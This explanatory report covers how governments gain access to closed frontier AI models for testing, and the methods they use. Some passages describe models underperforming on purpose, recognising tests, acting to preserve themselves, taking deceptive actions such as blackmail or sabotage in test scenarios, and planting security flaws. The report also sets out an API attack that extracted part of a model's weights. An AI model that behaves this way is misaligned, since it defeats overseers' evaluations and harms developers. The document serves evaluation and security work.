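# Government access to proprietary frontier AI models: the obstacles to public testing, and what agencies build instead

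## Who tests closed AI models for governments, and why they need permission

Public agencies test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, for abilities that could threaten security or public safety, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. A few private companies own most of these models and control the computers they run on, so an agency that wants to test one thoroughly, or before its public release, usually needs the company's cooperation. Testing bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom can only request that cooperation, while one body in the European Union has also had the power to require it since August 2026.

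### Closed models and what a test looks like

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its generality is a large part of what makes it hard to test. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a conventional tool performs one task, whereas frontier AI can serve many purposes and its full potential is still unclear. Testers therefore cannot list in advance everything they should check.

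An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its restrictions. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so those models are called closed, or proprietary. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer runs or licenses. They often do so through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the model and receive its outputs.

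An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can break into a badly protected server. Its testers set up a server of their own, leave a known flaw in the software and hide a file on the machine containing a random string of characters. They instruct the model to find the string. If the model returns exactly that string, the attempt scores 1, and otherwise 0. Outputs vary from one run to the next, so the testers repeat the attempt, say ten times, and seven successes make a score of 70%. (Ten attempts are few. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of seven out of ten fits a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.)

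A model that scores zero on a hacking test may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but refuse because its developer trained it to turn down requests to hack. To tell which, testers want a version without refusals or filters, and only the developer of a closed model can supply one.

A regulator can buy a car from a dealer and wreck it without asking the manufacturer. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A closed AI model, by contrast, stays on machines that the developer controls. Once the developer releases it, an agency can pay for the ordinary service like any other customer and learn a good deal that way. But it can't buy an unreleased model, a version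 with its safeguards off, or access to the weights. Some models never go on general sale. Anthropic, for example, has offered Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to approved partners. An agency needs either permission or a law to get access to any of these.

### Why a company's own tests do not settle the matter

Developers already test their models and publish much of what they find, but they have a financial interest in the results. That is the most obvious reason for a government to repeat the tests. The most demanding duties under the EU's AI Act still rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check such declarations, for example about evaluation results and the amount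 of computing power used.

Being public does not make a government tester independent, however. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US government had asked staff at its civilian testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre's findings could now be softened to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders cannot check which view is right.

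A second reason for governments to run their own tests, and probably the hardest for companies to answer, is that governments know things about weapons and their adversaries' hacking tools that they will not share with a company's testers. Companies often test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers acknowledge both this and that results change with the software tools around the model. An agency whose staff hold security clearances can in principle test the real task, but nobody outside can check the test. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can neither see nor contest the secret US benchmark for hacking ability.

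Government testing also lets agencies compare models from different companies. Each company picks its own tasks, tools and number of attempts, so two companies' published scores rarely measure the same thing. An agency can rank several companies' models by testing them against the same server with the same tools, but only if it knows which configuration of each model it has. When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing models from two rival companies in September 2026, neither Anthropic nor the European Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had, as The Next Web noted in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Different configurations can produce different results, so a ranking that ignores them may compare the models' safeguards instead of their abilities.

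### Which bodies can compel, and which can only ask

In the US, the UK and the EU, five public bodies do most of the testing or hold most of the authority over it. Their positions in December 2026 were as follows.

| Body | What it is | Can it make a developer open a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Research organisation inside the UK's science and technology department | No |
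| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing centre of the US Commerce Department | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US signals-intelligence and cyber agency | No, though it can label a model as dangerous without the developer's consent |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models | Yes, through the Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses |
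| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency, based in Greece | No |

UK AISI has obtained early access to frontier models by asking for it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a report covered by MLex in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but objected that it depends on companies' goodwill and has no link to any regulator that could act on its findings. The group wants a regulator with the power to compel access. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government tabled a clause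 in October that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. A month later the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in British law.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agency is small for the job, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November it had no permanent director.

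The NSA gained a role in testing closed models through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order created a class of "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They may also decline, and the order rules out using the scheme to create any compulsory licence or approval. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling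 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The details of how access works may stay secret, because the White House was planning not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Ten days after the order, the US Commerce Secretary used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended access for all customers to be sure of complying. A developer that has seen this may feel pressure to give the same government a preview, even though doing so is voluntary.

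Unlike the other agencies, the EU AI Office has legal backing to demand access to a model. Under Article 92 in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's paperwork leaves doubts, or to investigate risks that would affect the whole Union. The Commission may request access through an API or by other technical means, and may fine a provider that does not comply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of July 2026, makes clear that access can include the weights and everything the company's own employees can reach. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the Commission's preferred first step. The Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were for information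 rather than access to a model, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the signatories of the open letter were still urging the EU to move from requesting information to evaluating models.

ENISA and the AI Office are separate EU bodies that are easy to confuse because both have an interest in dangerous models. The AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand a model. ENISA received Mythos 5 after what an EU spokesman called "constructive engagement", according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The Next Web nevertheless presented ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an early example of the Act at work. The new powers, then a month old, may have helped the talks, but the Commission has not said whether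 they did.

The institute that had access to Mythos and Fable before release has no legal power to demand it. Developers are reluctant to give access to the office that does have this power because it is a regulator, according to RUSI. A company can show its model to a research institute without giving evidence to the body that might fine it.

### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

The practice dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met there with industry leaders, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records that governments agreed to see that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before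 and after release, and to plan for public testing staff and for sharing results. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from letting companies alone judge the safety of their models. The move was modest, because the statement left developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests and did not require any company to give access to a particular model, by a set date or at a set level.

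Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first task was to prepare for the models due out in 2024. The US institute grew out of an executive order issued that same autumn. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the institute survived. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, soon afterwards, OpenAI's o1, both before public release. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name, which RUSI reads as part of a wider turn towards national security.

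### The decisions an agency faces

An agency that wants to test a closed model has to make several decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. It first decides what question the test should answer, because that determines how much access it needs, from the model's outputs alone to its full internals. The test with the hidden string needs little more than a model that does not refuse, but a search for behaviour that a model conceals may need access to the weights.

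The agency then has to understand why the developer might refuse and which of its reasons deserve an answer. The developer may be worried about theft, cost, delay, or what a regulator will do with the result. The agency can then negotiate an agreement or, where a statute allows, demand access. If the developer is in another country, its home government also joins the negotiation, since it may have its own views on who sees the model.

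Before testing starts, the company will want to keep its weights and methods private, and the agency will want to keep classified test questions out of the company's logs. The agency then runs the test and decides what to tell the developer, other governments and the public. If the developer refuses or delays access, the agency must work out how much it can learn from the public service and from open-weight models.

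In the longer run, an agency must decide what to build for itself. It could develop stand-in models, testing tools or a national model, or just a staff able to use them. It must also decide how far it can rely on companies for technology, expertise and goodwill while it evaluates their products.

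## Deciding how much access a test needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside tester's request into access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it. An agency has to specify all three, because plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A tester who has the full training data but can see only the model's outputs will still struggle to find some hidden flaws, and one with deep access but only a few days may not have time to use it.

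### What each kind of access lets a tester learn

Suppose the model in the earlier test with the badly protected server fails all ten attempts to find the hidden string. It may have lacked the skill, refused, given up early, misused a tool or held back on purpose. The access an agency needs depends on which of these explanations it wants to rule out.

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include several things that only the developer can supply. The most useful is probably a version of the model with its safeguards off, which developers often call "helpful-only". Besides training a model to refuse, developers run filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A tester who can switch the filters on and off can tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved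 earlier in training, can help testers determine whether later safety training removed a skill or only made the model less likely to use it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. A tester who reads the raw reasoning may find that the model spotted the flaw in the server and then mistyped a command, which is much more worrying than missing the flaw altogether. But Anthropic conceded in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that a model's reasoning is often misleading, and that it had no workable test of how faithful the reasoning is.

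Grey-box access gives a tester a partial view of the model's inner workings, or some ability to change them. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An ordinary user sees only the chosen token. A tester who also sees the log-probabilities (the logarithms of those probabilities) can tell how close the model came to writing something else. If the right command had a 4% probability at the decisive step of the server test, a few dozen more attempts would probably produce it, but not if the probability was one in a billion.

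Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the tester chooses. A few dozen worked examples are unlikely to teach a model much about hacking, so if its score on a hacking test then jumps, it probably had the skill already. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, so an agency can use it to make a version without safeguards when the developer does not supply one.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output. A tester can train a simple detector to recognise the activations that accompany, say, deliberate underperformance, and then run it on the ten failed attempts. White-box access also lets the tester change activations and compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. Gradients make it much easier to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

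Testers can use white-box methods without being given the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. This restriction matters because deeper access increases the developer's risk of theft. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Anthropic had itself examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, partly to see whether the model recognised tests without saying so.

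### Information and time

A tester may interpret a failed server test differently after learning how the company set up and tested the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, may forbid attacks on computers. The company may have left security material out of the training data, or its own engineers may have got far better scores with better tools.

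Charnock and colleagues sort such information into training data, deployment settings, safety measures and the company's own test results, and distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of each. For test results, minimal disclosure is an assurance without supporting evidence, such as OpenAI's statement to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts, which an outsider could use to judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat this kind of material as separate from black-, grey- and white-box access, so an agency has to ask for it separately.

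Testers often get little time. UK AISI received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, about a week before release, and Anthropic's system card describes the institute's summary as written "on fairly short notice". The institute called its findings preliminary. It reported that the snapshot acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios, but cautioned that the absolute numbers did not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The institute built on a testing tool that Anthropic shared. A comparison between models, made largely with existing tools, is about what one would expect from a week's work. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

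The usual reference point for testing time is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most serious risks and most methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, though it is only an example. They found no developer that had given outsiders longer. The US executive order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the Code's figure.

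Other access periods are harder to compare. For the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions only "a limited period" of access. UK AISI had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

If a longer window lets testers start a month before release, they may examine a different version from the one the public gets, because developers keep changing the model until it ships. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, Anthropic found no significant difference between the snapshots it had shared and the final model on the points the testers studied.

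### The access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts of a request into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. They believe the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" practice in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed match in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, safeguards-off version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, design and performance of the safeguards, assurances about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
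| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how tokens are drawn, the filters' verdicts | Also tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, training towards a goal the tester defines, direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

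They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also think developers could offer AL2 today. Even AL1 would be more access than many tests get now. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often get only a black-box API, and UK AISI had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the time AL1 calls for.

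The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation. Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities), chains of thought and model versions with safeguards off, to be provided "as appropriate", and does not rank them. An agency facing a grave risk could therefore argue that the Code already calls for items that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. Appendix 3.2 supports this argument because it calls for testers to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and names fine-tuning as one technique.

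Researchers also define the access labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels for a RUSI taskforce that Google supported, but puts raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box. An agency that signs an agreement for "AL1 access" might therefore never see the model's reasoning, so it is safer for the agreement to list every item by name.

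### Evidence that outputs alone are not enough

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. Testers who see only outputs also cannot examine the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments.

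*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum, partly because their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A suspicious pattern in a model's activations may never lead to harm, whereas a working attack on a test server leaves little doubt. This advantage mostly applies to positive results, because the tester learns much less when a black-box test finds nothing.

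*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less testers can learn through prompts alone than by altering a model's activations or weights. The researchers used eight published methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions per method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five kinds of attack that work through prompts and six that alter the model's activations or weights. They measured recovery with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would score about 25%.

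The original model scored 70%. The method that made the model forget the most without wider damage lowered the score to 26%, so a tester who could only ask questions would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. Results for most of the other methods were similar. With one method, attacks raised the score no higher than 36%, but the model it produced could barely write fluently.

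Fine-tuning produced most of this recovery, using no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. With so little training, fine-tuning on biology papers probably uncovered what the model already knew instead of teaching it the subject.

The more useful finding for an agency is that fine-tuning usually gives an upper estimate of what prompts could extract. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied another attack, which most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The estimate was too low for the other five models, so it isn't reliable on its own, but testing with prompts gives no upper estimate at all. Attacks on the models' internals also took less computing than the leading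 prompt attacks, which helps when time is short.

These results come from quizzing versions of one small model that researchers had deliberately made forgetful. They show that asking a model questions is not enough to check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge, but they do not show how often a large closed model has hidden dangerous skills. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar lesson from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of drawing out abilities that a model's trainers had locked away. The lesson is that altering a model can expose abilities that prompts miss entirely. Agencies no longer have to build such attacks from scratch, since *TamperBench* (2026) gathers many of them into one toolkit.

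### Ruling out rare behaviour

For questions about how often a model does something, the difficulty is mostly arithmetic. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence. When p is small, that rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

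A thousand trials without misbehavior rule out only misbehavior rates above 0.3%. A model that misbehaves once in 400 trials would still pass such a test about 8% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, an agency needs about 300,000 clean trials. If each trial were an hour-long attempt to break into a server, finishing them in a week would take nearly 1,800 copies of the model running around the clock, and finishing them in 20 business days (four calendar weeks) would take about 450.

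Rates this low matter because people use these models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in 100,000 triggered some behaviour, that behaviour would occur more than 25,000 times a day.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about 52,000 prompts designed to tempt the model into acts such as blackmail or sabotage, half of them with extended reasoning switched on. The model never took a deceptive action in that half, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions at about one in 8,700. It took two in the other half, where the bound is about one in 4,100. These bounds assume that the prompts were independent, but Anthropic drew them from a suite of hand-built scenarios. If thousands of prompts were variations on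 a few stories, they count for far fewer than 26,000 trials. The system card also describes a hypothetical model that plants a security flaw in roughly one of every million coding tasks, which testing would probably miss. Catching that behavior at least once with 95% confidence would take about three million trials.

Log-probabilities can greatly reduce these numbers. A tester who knows exactly what the harmful output would be can run the model over it once and get its probability, without waiting for the model to produce it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of one in 100,000. By Liu and colleagues' reckoning, plain sampling would take about a million runs to estimate that probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs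 in Language Models* that sampling is even worse at lower rates, because it almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true rate is one in ten billion or far lower.

That calculation covers a single prompt. To estimate the risk over many prompts, Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) measured the probability p that each prompt in a small sample would produce a harmful output. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the score that one prompt in n exceeds should rise linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

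Researchers tested this forecasting method on four Claude models, using prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of obtaining such instructions with any one of 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings tested, 72% were that accurate, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

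An agency that borrows the method relies on its assumptions. The test prompts must resemble those that people will really send, but a determined attacker will adapt. The line must stay straight beyond the data, which nobody can check without running the larger test. The tester must also be able to write down the harmful output in advance, and the probability of one wording understates the risk if other wordings would do equal harm. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester still has to sample many lines of reasoning. A hacking attempt that runs to hundreds of steps is even harder to assess.

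A tester with access to activations can drop some of these assumptions. Liu and colleagues start many answers at once, pause them partway, and use the model's activations to guess which ones are heading towards the behaviour. Suppose two of 100 half-written answers seem to be. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their 2% of the probability, so each copy counts for 0.04%, and cuts the other 98 down to 50. If five of the copies end up showing the behaviour and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 0.2%. A hundred ordinary samples would most likely have shown no cases. Poor guesses waste the effort, but the estimate is still correct on average. The tester still needs an automatic way to score finished answers, but doesn't need to know the exact wording of a harmful one.

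*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a model's activations to estimate the rates of even rarer outputs, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but so far only for outputs of a single token.

The table below lists the least access an agency needs to answer some common questions, assuming it also has enough time and the right tools.

| Question | Least access that can answer it |
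|---|---|
| What can an ordinary user get the released model to do? | The public service |
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task at all? | Safeguards-off version, plus raw reasoning to interpret failures |
| Do the filters stop a determined attacker? | The model as released, plus the ability to switch filters on and off |
| Did the developer remove dangerous knowledge or only hide it? | Fine-tuning |
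| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning and activations, though neither can settle it for certain |
| Does a behaviour occur more than once in 1,000 trials? | Black-box access and about 3,000 clean trials |
| Does it occur more than once in 100,000 trials? | Black-box access and about 300,000 clean trials, or log-probabilities if the tester can specify the output |
| Does the model have a hidden trigger that no test prompt contains? | White-box access, without any guarantee of finding it |
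| Are the company's published test results sound? | Full internal test reports and the same version of the model |

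## Why developers hold back, and how good their reasons are

Fine-tuning access, raw reasoning and a version of the model without safeguards are among the most useful things a developer can give a tester, but also among the riskiest. Much of what outsiders know about developers' reluctance comes from outside researchers rather than the companies themselves. Charnock and colleagues, for example, name security risks and the strain on a company's staff as the two main obstacles to deeper access. A developer may also withhold access because a government asked it to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

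### Theft and reverse engineering

If a company's model weights are stolen, it cannot get them back or restore the safeguards that a thief removes, so every extra person, account or machine with access adds to the risk for the company and the public. Even a tester without access to the weights might work some of them out from the model's outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered part of several commercial models through an ordinary API.

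They attacked the last step of the model's calculation. By that point a language model has reduced its input to a list of h numbers, g. Researchers call h the hidden dimension, and it gives a rough idea of the model's size. The model multiplies g by its projection layer, a matrix W with l rows and h columns, to get the scores z = Wg, one for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually in the thousands.

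If h were only 2, every set of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, and an outsider who had seen two different responses could build any third one by mixing them. An attacker can therefore find h by sending many random prompts, recording all the scores, and counting how many responses it takes before each new one is just a mixture of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this count, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each further independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the contributions dropped sharply after the 2,047th. The same calculation also recovers W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

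Commercial APIs did not show all the scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word. The researchers added a bias to four tokens at a time, large enough to lift them into the top five alongside the token that was most likely without any bias. From each of the four log-probabilities, they subtracted that token's log-probability and the known bias, which left the difference between the two tokens' original scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 25,000 such queries reveal all the scores for one prompt.

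OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed the results. Two of its small models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, and extracting their projection layers cost about $4 and $12. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the projection layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, to keep the weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions.

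OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defences, rejecting any query that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak at about the same time. They warned that removing logit bias altogether would work but could make an API much less useful.

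The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it holds about 262 million weights (a hidden dimension of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason. In its toy model, nearly nine-tenths of the information in one matrix below the last layer had no effect on any output, so no number of queries could recover it. Real models may differ, though, and a competitor would be content with a model that behaves the same way.

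An agency that wants log-probabilities can answer this worry fairly easily. It needs them to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs, but it doesn't need logit bias. Finding the hidden dimension of ada, the smallest of the models, took up to two million queries, most of which repeated the same prompts with different biases. A company that logs a named agency's queries would probably notice so many repeated prompts.

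A more practical way for competitors to copy a model is to train their own on its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, so an agency that requests raw reasoning is requesting material that competitors want. Anthropic listed security-research programmes among the routes that fraudsters exploited most, and it has tightened its checks on those programmes. But its statement does not mention government testers, and the three developers collected the exchanges with the kind of access that ordinary customers have.

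People with access to a model may be a greater security risk than log-probabilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from an AI training startup. The contractor was a supplier, not a government tester, but a company could fairly ask why an agency's contractors would be any safer. The agency's best answer is to ask for less access, by running its tests on the developer's machines and never holding a copy of the weights.

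### Leaks of findings and trade secrets

A thorough test can produce a dangerous report. If testers find wording that gets past a model's filters, anyone who reads their report can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learn things that would help an attacker.

Testers also learn about the company, and they may unintentionally pass that knowledge to its rivals. A tester who has seen how one developer sets its filters will still know this when advising the next. Government testers see many models, and UK AISI alone assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

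Auditors in other industries handle similar secrets, and Charnock and colleagues propose borrowing their methods, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and rules that limit each person's access to what the job requires. An agency could also assign a separate team to each developer, but that would be hard for an agency as small as CAISI, and someone would still need to see all the results to compare models.

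Citizens can request documents from public bodies but mostly not from private testers, so a company may worry that government testing will expose its design details or bad results. However, US freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and Executive Order 14409 makes access subject to terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

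The US government has been less willing to release documents than companies might fear. It declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This suggests that the administration would rather withhold documents than release them, but the dispute concerned the government's own rules, so it does not show how well an agency would protect a company's files in court.

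### Staff time and delayed releases

Company staff have to set up the testers' access, answer their questions and monitor what they do. The people best suited to this may well be busy finishing the model. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may have nobody with experience of the necessary safeguards. Common standards would leave less to negotiate for each test, and a single contact person could handle most of the agency's questions. For companies of this size, the demand on staff time seems a poor reason to refuse a test, though a good reason to ask that it be orderly.

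Delay is a more serious complaint, and it helped hold up the US executive order in May 2026. The draft invited companies to submit models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

On 21 May President Trump postponed the signing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls to the president from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

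The companies disagreed about the delay. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary scheme while the limit was still 90 days. Sacks was a venture capitalist by then, not a developer. Kahn does not give Musk's or Zuckerberg's own reasons for objecting.

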